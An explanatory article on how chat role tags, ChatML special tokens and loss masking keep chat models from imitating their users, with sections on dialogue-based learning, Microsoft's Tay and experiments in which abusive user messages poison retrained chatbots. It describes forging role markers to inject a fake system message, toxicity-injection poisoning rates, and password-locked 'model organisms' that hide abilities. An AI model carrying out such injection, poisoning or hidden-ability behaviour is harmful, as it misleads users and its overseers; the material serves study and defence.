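# Role tags in chat training data: how separating user from assistant text limits what a language model learns from its users

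## How a chat model is trained and what a role tag is

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to reply to messages, as ChatGPT and Claude do. The model reads each conversation as one long text, in which markers called role tags show who wrote each message: the user, the assistant (the model itself), or the system (whoever set the conversation up). Developers train chat models on large collections of tagged conversations, and usually they train the model to write only the assistant's messages, while it reads the users' messages as context. This limits how far a model takes on the habits and opinions of the people who talk to it, though their ratings of its replies can still steer later training.

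### From raw text to a chat model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce text, software picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. To train the model, developers run it on existing text and check the probability it gave to the actual next token at each position. The loss is a number that rises as those probabilities fall, and training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the loss. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the guide to a widely used software library, emphasizes that a chat model also only continues a sequence of tokens. The software around the model adds the separate speech bubbles that users see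 on screen.

The developer first pretrains the model by next-token prediction on an enormous body of text. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used 400 billion tokens, mostly filtered web pages and internet books, with some Python code (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021). Web text includes dialogue, such as interviews and forum threads, but no uniform tag marks the speakers, and every token counts toward the loss whoever wrote it. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document.

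The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People, or now often other models, write example replies to a range of requests, and the base model trains on them with the same loss as before. To train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and built a set of about 13,000 prompts with example replies (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). SFT changes the model's behavior quickly. In an exercise from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small base model at first rambles, repeats the request and produces malformed role tags. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same requests concisely and stops.

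Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses judgements in place of example text. OpenAI's contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The chat model then wrote new answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to the plain GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and Lambert reports that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing budget.

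### Why a base model answers a question with a question

In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, probably because questions often appear in lists in its training text. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3, told to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting what would come next on a random web page. Making a model larger does not by itself fix this. When Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a very large base model, was given a sentence to continue about who was president of the United States in 2006, it correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar properties of the year 2009.

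Early on, programmers got a base model to reply by giving it a document written as a conversation. They typed some lines alternating between "User:" and "Assistant:", or "Human:" and "AI:", ended on the assistant's label and let the model continue. The text after such a label in a transcript is nearly always a reply, so the model wrote a reply. Askell and colleagues used a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. A prompt with a single sample conversation seemed to do worse with human raters. The team left out models with no prompt because these would have been very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format.

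A prompt of this kind does not change the model's weights. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference between prompting and fine-tuning with a list of numbers. A model that reads the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the same list doesn't make the model predict 64 at the start of a new text, but it does make similar lists slightly more likely in what the model writes. A user's message affects a chat model in the same way as the list in the prompt. Learning to write as users do would require a change to the weights.

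With typed labels, a base model tends to finish the assistant's line and then write the human's next one, as a developer complained in the OpenAI forum thread *How to get just one response in a completion LLM*. Askell and colleagues used the string "Human:" both as a label and as a stop signal, so the reply ended once the model wrote it. The labels were also ordinary text that anyone could type.

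### ChatML, token by token

OpenAI built role labels into its input format in March 2023, when it opened the model behind ChatGPT to outside programmers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, earlier GPT models took unstructured text, while the new ones took a sequence of messages with metadata. Software still converted this sequence into tokens before the model read it. OpenAI called the format Chat Markup Language, or ChatML. Each message has a header that names the role and contents that hold the text.

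Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, written for customers who used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, gives the actual token numbers for a conversation in which the user has typed one word, "Hello":

| Token number | What it stands for | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 100264 | start of a message | special token |
| 882 | the word "user" | ordinary text |
| 198 | a line break | ordinary text |
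| 9906 | the word "Hello" | ordinary text |
| 100265 | end of a message | special token |
| 100264 | start of a message | special token |
| 78191 | the word "assistant" | ordinary text |

The input ends there, after the header of a message with no contents, and the model writes the rest. Hugging Face calls this open header the generation prompt and warns that without it a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. If "user" rather than "assistant" follows the last start marker, the model writes a user turn.

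Special tokens are vocabulary entries that developers reserve for markers. ChatML uses them for the start and end of a message but writes the role's name in ordinary text, so developers can add a new role or an extra label to the header without new vocabulary. OpenAI relied on this when it advised programmers to put sample dialogues in system messages whose headers carried an additional name, "example_user" or "example_assistant". Ordinary text is safe in the header only because the start marker, token 100264, comes before it. The word "user" is part of a role tag only when it directly follows that token.

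Other developers split role tags into tokens differently. Microsoft's small model Phi-3 uses a single special token, number 32001, for the whole assistant tag. Each chat model comes with its own chat template, the rule that turns a list of messages into one tagged token sequence. Hugging Face shows two models built from the same base model that use different markers, and warns that using the wrong markers makes such models drastically worse.

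### Forged markers and the end of a turn

All this depends on users being unable to produce the markers themselves. A careless program pastes the user's message between written-out copies of the markers and converts the whole string into tokens at once. A user can then forge a system message by typing the end marker, a start marker and the word "system". OpenAI's ChatML document labelled this raw form unsafe and compared the risk to SQL injection, an attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes the same flaw in that company's first template, which a user could break by typing one of its markers because they were plain strings.

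The fix is to tokenize the user's text separately, with recognition of special tokens turned off, and then insert the real markers by number. In Mistral's later templates, the markers exist only as numbers, and no typed string turns into one. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, shows that with Phi-3 the typed assistant tag becomes token 32001 when recognition is on, but six ordinary tokens, made up of punctuation and word fragments, when it is off. Willison found that many programs did not turn recognition off.

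Some software rejects such text, which causes its own problems. In *Disallowed special token found*, a post on the forum of the coding-tool company Sourcegraph, krzysztop reported that an assistant rejected files from a course on language models because they contained ChatML's start marker. The reply was that the block was deliberate, to guard against prompt injection.

The end marker shows where a reply ends, as the string "Human:" did in 2021. Every assistant message in the training data ends with it, so the model learns to give it a high probability once a reply is complete. Software stops generating text when that token appears, which is why Microsoft told its customers to set the marker as a stop signal. Both the training and the software are necessary because the model always produces a next token, and in a transcript another user message usually follows a finished assistant message.

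### What OpenAI claimed for the format

The ChatML document was a short file in OpenAI's public Python repository, which OpenAI removed after version 1.0 of the software. When the developer hanchung.lee asked about the document's future on the company's forum, Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI replied that there were no current plans to publish it again. The text is still available in *openai's chat markup language*, a copy that edwardzjl (2023) posted on GitHub.

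The ChatML document's main claim is about prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read, in the hope that the model follows them. OpenAI wrote that ChatML "makes explicit to the model the source of each piece of text", particularly the boundary between human and AI text. The company saw this as "an opportunity to mitigate and eventually solve injections", because the model could distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's.

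Reserved tokens stop a user from forging a tag, but they don't stop a user from claiming, inside a correctly tagged message, that the developer has sent new orders. The tag still identifies the message as the user's, but this helps only if the model has been trained to act on that information. In early 2023, that training had hardly begun. According to edwardzjl's copy of the same document, OpenAI had so far trained on only a few system messages, and its models responded much more strongly to examples in user messages. Programmers whose system message had no effect could try moving the instructions into a user message.

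### Newer roles

Templates have since grown more detailed. OpenAI's (2025) guide to harmony, the format used by its open gpt-oss models, lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The developer role holds the application builder's instructions, which most people call the system prompt, while the system role holds settings such as the current date and how long the model should reason. The roles are listed in order of priority. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow the system message over the developer's and the developer's over the user's, with tool output last. Experiments are needed to determine whether models actually follow such an order.

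Leaving role names as ordinary text is useful for tool messages. When the model calls a weather service, for example, it ends its message with a special token that signals the software to run the tool, and the result comes back under a tag that contains the tool's name. A fixed list of special tokens could not cover every tool that programmers might write.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning usually has no role of its own. In OpenAI's harmony format, it belongs to the assistant role but goes in a "channel" named analysis, separate from the final channel that users see. OpenAI advises against showing users the analysis channel because it did not train that text to the same safety standards. It also tells programmers to remove old reasoning from the conversation once the model has given its final answer, except where tool calls are involved.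 Templates for Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma models also keep reasoning in a separate field of the assistant's message.

Role tags are part of the text a model reads, but they don't determine what it learns to write, however many roles the template has. Hugging Face's guide includes a training example in which the template joins a question about whether the moon or the sun is bigger and its answer into one tagged string. Plain next-token prediction on that string would train the model to write the question and the tags as well as the answer. To exclude the question, a developer also has to apply a loss mask, which removes chosen tokens from the loss but leaves them in the model's input. The mask is a setting in the training software and is not part of the token sequence.

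## When chatbots learned by copying their users

Developers of some earlier chatbots trained them to imitate their users' messages and not their own. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) calls this dialogue-based learning. After releasing a chatbot, the developer periodically retrains it on its recent conversations. The training software treats each user message as the reply the model should learn to give, with the few messages before it as context. The bot's own messages serve only as context, because imitating them would reinforce its mistakes. This is a cheap source of human-written training text, but it also lets users directly influence what the bot later writes to other people.

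### The self-feeding chatbot

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) described a "self-feeding chatbot" that learned by copying its users. They observed that a chatbot has most of its conversations after its release, and that developers normally don't use these for training. The usual alternative, paying people to talk to each other, was expensive.

The bot first learned from PersonaChat, a collection of short conversations in which pairs of crowdworkers got to know each other. To reply, it ranked about 128,000 lines that people had written for PersonaChat and sent the one that best fitted the last two messages.

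The team then had crowdworkers chat with the bot. After each user message, a separate part of the model estimated how satisfied the user was. This is easier than judging the bot's reply in isolation, since dissatisfied users tend to write things like "What are you talking about?" If the estimate was above a threshold, the software saved the user's message as the right reply to the conversation before it. If it was below, the bot apologized and asked what it should have said, and the software saved the answer as a second kind of training example. In one conversation, a user asked the bot about its last mistake, and it replied that it had a toothpick business. When asked for a better answer, the user wrote, "told me about a recent mistake."

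To test the bot, Hancock and colleagues had it pick the real human reply from 20 candidates. After training on 20,000 PersonaChat examples, it was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 replies from satisfied users raised this to 35.4%, and then adding 60,000 answers users gave to the bot's question raised it to 39.7%. The gains were much smaller when the bot started with all 131,000 PersonaChat examples. Accuracy rose from 44.7% to 45.0% with the satisfied users' replies alone, and to 46.3% with both kinds of new example.

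Training the bot on its own messages made it worse. Adding about 33,000 of them to the 20,000 PersonaChat examples cut accuracy from 30.3% to 19.3%. Adding only the messages that seemed to have satisfied users still lowered accuracy to 22.7%.

The conversation history in this experiment already contained tokens that marked the speaker. The bot still learned to write like its users because the team trained it to imitate the users' messages.

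The method also relied on both speakers having the same role. In small talk, the bot could have written almost anything the human writes. Hancock and colleagues cautioned that it was unclear whether users' replies would still be useful when the bot and the human have different roles. An assistant such as ChatGPT has a different role from its users. People ask it to fix their code or explain a letter, so a model that copied them would produce requests for help.

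Developers therefore now do the reverse, training the model to imitate the assistant's messages and usually using a loss mask to exclude the user's messages from the loss. This is consistent with the poor results from training the 2019 bot on its own messages, because those messages were unselected or barely selected, while developers commission the replies in a modern fine-tuning set or select them for quality.

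### What happened with Tay

The crowdworkers in the 2019 experiment were told to talk as they would to someone they had just met. Some gave poor answers or misunderstood the task, but they had little reason to sabotage the bot. The public had treated an earlier chatbot much less kindly. On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a bot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter. Fortune (2016) quoted the company's pitch: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Within 16 hours, Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist, and Microsoft had taken it offline.

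Weeks and colleagues describe Tay as a case of dialogue-based learning, but add that the incident left limited technical information about how training after release could make a chatbot abusive. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft built Tay from anonymized public data and material by professional comedians. In an apology quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching program, Microsoft vice president Peter Lee wrote that the company had installed filters and stress-tested the bot, and had expected it to improve through contact with more people. He blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

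Tay posted many of its offensive tweets because users told it to repeat after them. Fortune attributed at least part of the problem to a design that had Tay repeat users' statements to keep them talking. The flyingpenguin blog post *Repeat After Me* attributes the repetition to a rule left over from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot library, which would mean that these tweets involved no learning.

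But repetition can't explain everything Tay posted. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered, "It was made up." Tay could have got this from its original data, from other users or from a badly written rule, and the public record doesn't show which. Tay shows that the public will try to corrupt a chatbot, but it is weak evidence about what retraining on users' messages does.

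### How abuse spreads through retraining

Weeks and colleagues measured that effect under controlled conditions, with two small chatbots that composed their own replies. They built one by fine-tuning BART, a language model with 140 million weights, on about 13,000 everyday conversations from websites for English learners. The other was a version of BlenderBot with 400 million weights, which Facebook had trained on curated conversations that emphasized qualities such as empathy and knowledge.

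Experiments with human users would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so other chatbots simulated the users. In each run, the team retrained a chatbot on 60,000 pairs of context and reply, in which the reply was always a simulated user's message. They varied the share of conversations that contained abuse and repeated each condition five times. After each run, they gave the retrained chatbot 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 abusive ones, and used a classifier to count the toxic replies. The team tried several kinds of abusive message, and the table shows the highest average rate of toxic replies for each condition.

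| Conversations containing abuse | BART chatbot, ordinary inputs | BlenderBot, ordinary inputs | BART chatbot, abusive inputs | BlenderBot, abusive inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 0.64% | 0.58% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.20% | 13.78% | 4.74% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 2.66% | 37.80% | 31.78% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 7.60% | 60.52% | 43.22% |

When 1% of conversations contained abuse, a polite user would hardly ever have received a toxic reply, but at 30% the BART chatbot gave one to more than a fifth of ordinary inputs. Abusive inputs drew toxic replies at much lower levels of abuse. BlenderBot gave fewer toxic replies to ordinary inputs, and Weeks and colleagues suspect this was because its training conversations were curated. The true rates were probably higher than those in the table, since the classifier missed about a third of toxic messages in its own tests.

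These models were tiny compared with current ones, and the team acknowledged that they did not know how simulating users had affected the results. Reaching a 30% share on a popular service would also require a large, coordinated effort. Still, the experiment shows that a chatbot that learns to write its users' messages can pass on one user's abuse to another who has done nothing to provoke it. The Tay episode had left this mechanism in doubt.

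When the team removed training messages that a toxicity classifier flagged, the BART chatbot's rate of toxic replies to ordinary inputs fell from 22% to zero. But the rate was still 8% for abusive inputs designed to evade such a classifier. Marking toxic replies with control tokens instead of removing them worked about as well. Unlike filtering, loss masking doesn't require identifying bad messages, because it excludes every user message from imitation.

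An anecdote suggests that the problem also occurs without an organized attack. In an online discussion of fine-tuning, a commenter said that a friend had trained a customer service model in 2021 on the users' messages as well as the assistant's. When the friend demonstrated it to a potential customer, the model made an extremely inappropriate sexual comment. The friend eventually worked out that a user had once said the same thing to the model. The story is second-hand, and the commenter named neither the company nor the model.

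### Sending a message doesn't train the model

Microsoft's slogan for Tay suggested a bot that learned from every exchange. A message to one of today's chatbots leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a new conversation starts afresh. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, calls the belief that chatbots learn from each exchange one of the most common misconceptions about language models. Willison had heard from people who wasted weeks pasting information into ChatGPT in the hope of training a better bot.

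Willison also quotes Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, as saying that Claude runs on tens of thousands of identical servers. They all load the same model file, which never changes after loading. If a user's message altered the weights, the copies would soon differ.

Memory features can let a chatbot use details from earlier conversations without the model having learned them. When a user mentions a name or a preference, ChatGPT can save a short note, which the software adds to the context of later conversations. The model then uses the name because it is in the text it reads, and deleting the note removes the name from that text.

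A user's message can change a model's weights only later, if the developer stores the conversation, selects it for a training set and trains on it. The self-feeding chatbot also learned this way, in batches. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information from users, human trainers and researchers as one of three main sources of training data, along with public internet content and material from partners.

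### Which developers train on conversations

Most large developers reserve the right to train on consumers' conversations. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September that most major chatbots use conversations for training by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as tools that collect conversations to improve their responses, and explains how to opt out.

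OpenAI may train on what individuals write in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Opting out applies to new conversations. The company also excludes Temporary Chats, which don't appear in the user's history. It doesn't train on customers' data from its business products or programming interface (API) unless they opt in.

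Google's privacy notice for Gemini, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, ties training to a setting called Keep Activity. When the setting is on, Google can use chats to train its generative models, and human reviewers help with some of the work. Turning it off keeps future chats out of training unless the user sends feedback. Under an earlier notice, dated March 2025, the activity setting was on by default for adults. In May 2026, Google added that the activity settings don't control whether it processes chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

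heise online's *Opt-out required* noted that Anthropic had set itself apart from competitors by not training on consumers' chats. That changed in August 2025, when Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) told users of its Free, Pro and Max plans that they had until October 8 to choose whether to allow training, and that they could not use Claude after that date without choosing. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if they agree and for 30 days if they don't. The change did not apply to business customers or the API.

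Even when users refuse to let Anthropic train on their chats, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team, according to its article *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude. Its article *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that before using chats people have agreed to share, the company separates them from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data.

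When a user clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. After such a click, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may also train on it.

A user who switches off training at Anthropic keeps new chats out of future training, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that earlier data stays in training runs that have already begun and in finished models.

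The OpenAI and Anthropic policies set out which conversations the companies may use, but they don't specify whose messages in a conversation the model learns to write, which depends on the loss mask.

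## Leaving user messages out of the loss

### The full loss and the masked loss

If the model gave a token the probability p, the loss for that token is −log p, where log is the natural logarithm. It is zero when the model was certain of the token and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The full loss is the sum over every token:

full loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the bar means "given". The masked loss is the same sum with each term multiplied by a factor mₜ, which is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others:

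masked loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, used this formula to train Tülu, a family of open chat models. They computed the loss on every token between an assistant tag and the next user tag, including the end marker. Practice has changed little since then. *NeoHorse-1* (2026), which describes the training of an agent model, computes the loss on the assistant's reasoning, tool calls, visible answers and end markers, and leaves out system instructions, user messages and tool results. The fine-tuning recipe in Thinking Machines' *Chat SFT* also trains on assistant turns.

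Suppose a user writes "Tell me jokes" and the assistant replies "I refuse". The two losses below use invented probabilities and leave out the role tags.

| Token | Written by | p | −log p | Mask factor | Counted in masked loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | user | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0 | 0 |
| me | user | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| jokes | user | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| I | assistant | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
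| refuse | assistant | 0.4 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 |
| end marker | assistant | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Total | | | 11.04 | | 1.83 |

The user's three words contribute 9.21 of the 11.04, or 83%. User messages are also harder to predict than replies in real conversations, because the question narrows down the reply, while there is much less to indicate what a user will ask. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* that base models gave a lower probability per token to prompts than to their replies.

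Improbable tokens also have more effect on training. Each token counted in the loss pushes up the model's raw score for that token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. That strength is 0.98 for "Tell" and 0.2 for the end marker. In this example, the user's words supply about two-thirds of the total push under the full loss and none under the masked loss.

Most training software reports an average instead of a sum. The full loss in the example averages 1.84 over six tokens, and the masked loss averages 0.61 over three. Both averages come from the same set of predictions, so the lower one doesn't mean the model is better.

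### What the mask does not block

A language model builds an internal representation at each token position, layer by layer. Later positions use the representations at earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, so the probability of "refuse" depends on how the model processed "Tell me jokes". To work out how each weight should change, the training software traces the loss on "refuse" back through this calculation, including the part that processed the user's words.

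*EKLAV* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that masking a token removes its direct loss but not its influence on the loss of later tokens. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), which proposes a new model design, likewise notes that in its own fine-tuning the mask selects which terms enter the loss, but gradients from the assistant's tokens still flow through the processing of user and system text.

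In the example, the masked loss doesn't train the model to predict "jokes" after "Tell me". But training still changes how the model represents "jokes", in ways that make "I refuse" a more likely continuation. The model applies the same weights at every position, whoever wrote the token, so learning to read users' messages changes weights that it would also use to write them.

Singh and colleagues showed that masked text can have a lasting effect. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to rank tables by how well they answered a question. One version of the prompt contained only the question and the tables, while the other also included a larger model's reasoning about the ranking. The loss covered only the final ranking in both versions, and neither model received the larger model's reasoning at test time. The model trained with the reasoning in its prompts averaged 5.5 points higher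 on four benchmarks that were not part of the training data. The reasoning was chosen to be useful, so ordinary user messages may not have an effect of the same size.

A model doesn't get better at producing user messages that are left out of the loss, and may get worse. When Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned models on replies alone, the models assigned lower probability to the training prompts than the base models had. The probability of the replies hardly changed, except in one of the three model families they tested.

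*Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Agents trained only on the commands predicted the terminal's output less well than the base model did. At the start of training, the weight changes that helped the agents predict commands resembled those that helped them predict output. The two soon became almost unrelated, so further training on commands no longer helped with the output.

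### Marks's advice

The alignment researcher Sam Marks argues for masking user messages in *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data*. Marks calls training on the whole transcript by far the most common mistake in empirical alignment research, and reports seeing it in almost every project Marks supervises. Masking helps because researchers usually want a model to respond in a certain way to certain queries, without learning to write the queries itself.

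In Marks's example, a user asks for a joke and the assistant refuses to engage in humor. The user then writes "Good one", and the assistant refuses to recognize sarcasm. A developer can turn this conversation into two training examples, each ending in one of the replies with everything before it masked, or into a single example in which both replies count toward the loss.

Wang and colleagues computed the loss on all the replies in a conversation at once. *NeoHorse-1* made a separate example for each user request and masked all earlier turns. This suits a model that reasons before answering, because the chat template in *NeoHorse-1* removes the reasoning from earlier turns, leaving those replies without part of what the model should have written.

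When a commenter asked how far the warning applied to commercial products, Marks said it was mainly meant for research, and that it would be mildly surprising if the mistake often caused strange effects in standard commercial settings. If researchers train a model on a narrow set of replies to see what else changes, and the loss also includes the users' queries, they can't tell whether a change came from the replies or the queries. For the same reason, *MathShikkha* (2026), which compared two ways to train small models on math problems in Bangla, used an identical mask for both.

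Others in the discussion agreed for practical reasons. One had trained "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw for researchers to study, such as a password-locked model that hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The commenter found it easier to install the behavior without damaging the model's other abilities when only the assistant's tokens counted toward the loss, and thought that masking mattered most with long system prompts.

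The commenter suggested two causes. The first is that researchers often use LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and irrelevant tokens may use up its limited capacity. The second is that system prompts are often identical across many transcripts, so the model memorizes them word for word, as it would any text it trained on repeatedly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise warns of wasted training signal and memorized prompts. The story of the 2021 customer service model comes from the same discussion as Marks's advice.

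A commenter in that discussion wondered whether models could learn to imitate users from quotations in assistant messages, even with user messages masked. Assistants often quote the user's request, sometimes whole paragraphs of it, and these quotations count toward the loss because they are part of an assistant message. But the commenter also noted that a model might learn to recognize and copy useful passages from the current conversation without learning enough about users' messages to write similar ones from scratch.

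### How masks go wrong

A developer can leave out the mask without noticing. Gottesman (2024) warns in *Mask Your User Tokens* that people who only plug their own data into ready-made fine-tuning scripts, even popular ones, can miss such problems.

Other errors come from how the software finds the replies. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* demonstrates a tool that searches each conversation for the model's assistant header and counts the tokens after it toward the loss. The developer types in the header by hand, and it has to match the model's chat template. If the developer enters a Llama header while training a model that uses ChatML, the search finds no replies.

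In conversations with several turns, if the software masks only the text before the first reply, every later user message counts toward the loss. The mask still looks correct on single-turn examples. Masking everything before the last reply discards earlier replies that the model could have learned from, but it doesn't train the model to imitate users.

Singh and colleagues found that some chat templates insert an empty reasoning block into any reply that lacks one, and the model then trains on this block unless the developer masks it too. Their software originally looked for the end of the block by converting the closing tag into tokens by itself and searching the conversation for those tokens. This could fail because the way a tag splits into tokens depends on the characters next to it. They switched to finding the tag in the readable text and working out which token it fell on. They also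 searched only the assistant's reply, since a user's message may mention the same tag.

The mask must also line up with the model's predictions, which are for the next token. If the mask is one position too early, the loss includes the last token of the assistant header and leaves out the end marker. The model then isn't trained to end its reply.

These errors may not show up in the training figures. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that the loss still falls smoothly when a developer wrongly trains a model on tool results. One commenter on Marks's post discovered a missing mask only because an interpretability tool, which examines a model's internal activity, indicated that the model was making oddly strong predictions about what the human would do before the human had written anything. The commenter added that having the model write a few user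 turns would have revealed the same thing, but researchers rarely try this. A simpler check is to convert the tokens that count toward the loss back into text before training and read them.

### Does it help to predict the prompt?

Another commenter doubted that training on the whole transcript is generally a mistake in practice. Models often improve when they also train on a related side task, and pretraining relies on this. Several teams have tested this by comparing masked and unmasked training.

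In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024), Shi, Yang and colleagues proposed "instruction modelling", which includes the user's instruction in the loss as well as the reply, but leaves out the template's tokens. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, on seven datasets and tested it on 21 benchmarks. On one dataset of about 3,000 examples, the average score across 18 conventional tests was 46.6 with the masked loss and 49.0 with instruction modelling. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate for one dataset rose from 4.4% to 9.8%. With LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, the win rate was 33% with either method.

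The benefit was largest when instructions were long and replies short, or when there were few training examples. Shi and colleagues attribute it to less overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. After training on LIMA, the model trained with instruction modelling predicted the training replies slightly worse than the masked model, but predicted replies from a different dataset better. Much of the gain on the conventional tests came from avoiding the drop in scores that fine-tuning can cause. The base model scored 49.3 before any fine-tuning, and instruction modelling beat that score with only one of the seven datasets. Shi and colleagues did not propose the method as a general replacement for masking.

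Chatterjee and colleagues tried settings between the two extremes. They multiplied the loss on prompt tokens by one number and the loss on reply tokens by another, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.2, which gave 35 usable combinations. They applied each combination to five base models and three datasets, training 525 models, and tested them on five benchmarks.

The usual masked loss, with a prompt multiplier of 0 and a response multiplier of 1, did not have the best average score in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best setting beat it by 6.55% on average, and by 20% in one case. The full loss, with both multipliers at 1, had the best average score in only one pairing. On individual benchmarks, Chatterjee and colleagues found that a prompt multiplier above zero was best in 43 of 75 cases.

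These figures make masking look worse than it is. If all 35 settings were equally good, the usual one would come first in only one of every 35 comparisons on average, so it is unremarkable that it won none of the 15. Choosing the best of 35 scores after seeing them also inflates the gain. When the team further trained the models with the best settings on preferences, those models led conventionally trained ones by an average of 2.4%. But before that extra training, the lead exceeded 10% in six of the 15 pairings, which is hard to attribute to luck.

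Some of the 525 models were trained on prompts alone, with no loss on the replies. With the largest dataset, these models outscored their base models on four of the five benchmarks. Learning to write users' requests apparently made them better at carrying out requests, as one would expect from the side-task argument.

The two studies disagree about when to include the prompt in the loss. Shi and colleagues saw the largest gains with long prompts and short replies, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues found that higher prompt multipliers went with longer replies relative to the prompts. The second finding compares only three training datasets, so it is a weak basis for a rule.

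Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, tested masking where training text is scarce. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights on 30,000 synthetic math problems in nine languages, once with the prompts masked and once without. They tested both versions on 250 school-level problems in each of seven languages. Masking lowered the average score from 39.4 to 38.7, or from 31.8 to 29.7 when English and French are excluded. The team suggests that the extra loss on the prompts may help a model understand the languages better.

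The explanation is reasonable, but the difference is small. The unmasked model solved 12 more of the 1,750 test problems than the masked one. It solved 15 more in Yoruba but 3 fewer in the other six languages combined. The masked model did better in Igbo, Hausa, English and French. The difference could easily be chance, since there was only one training run for each condition.

### Predicting tools and users

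More recent experiments have tested the side-task idea on agents, whose conversations contain long stretches of tool output. Zhang and colleagues kept the prompts masked but included the terminal's output in the loss, which made up about 45% of their training tokens. After fine-tuning, a 4-billion-weight model succeeded in 4.4% of its attempts at a set of terminal tasks, against 4.5% for a model trained only on commands. After both models went through the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on output as well scored 7.2% and the other 5.6%. With a larger model, including the output lowered the success rate for single attempts from 12.3% to 11.0%, but raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts from 23.6% to 27.0%.

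*What Broke & Why* describes training on tool output as ruinous, because the model learns to invent a tool's output instead of calling the tool. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this is not inevitable. In their setup, the agent's software supplies the terminal output, so the agent never has to write it. The danger is probably greatest when a model doesn't end its message after a tool call and goes on to write the result itself.

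The weight given to the side task also matters. *ECHO* (2026) added the prediction of terminal output to reinforcement learning. At a weight of 0.1, the added task already stopped helping or did harm. At 0.2, some agents collapsed into producing predictable but useless output.

The benefit may not come from learning what the tools do. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the true next observation in the training targets with one from elsewhere in the same environment. The agents' predictions became much less accurate, but the agents still performed substantially better than the base model. A study that finds an improvement from training on unmasked text therefore needs a similar control to show that the text's content caused it.

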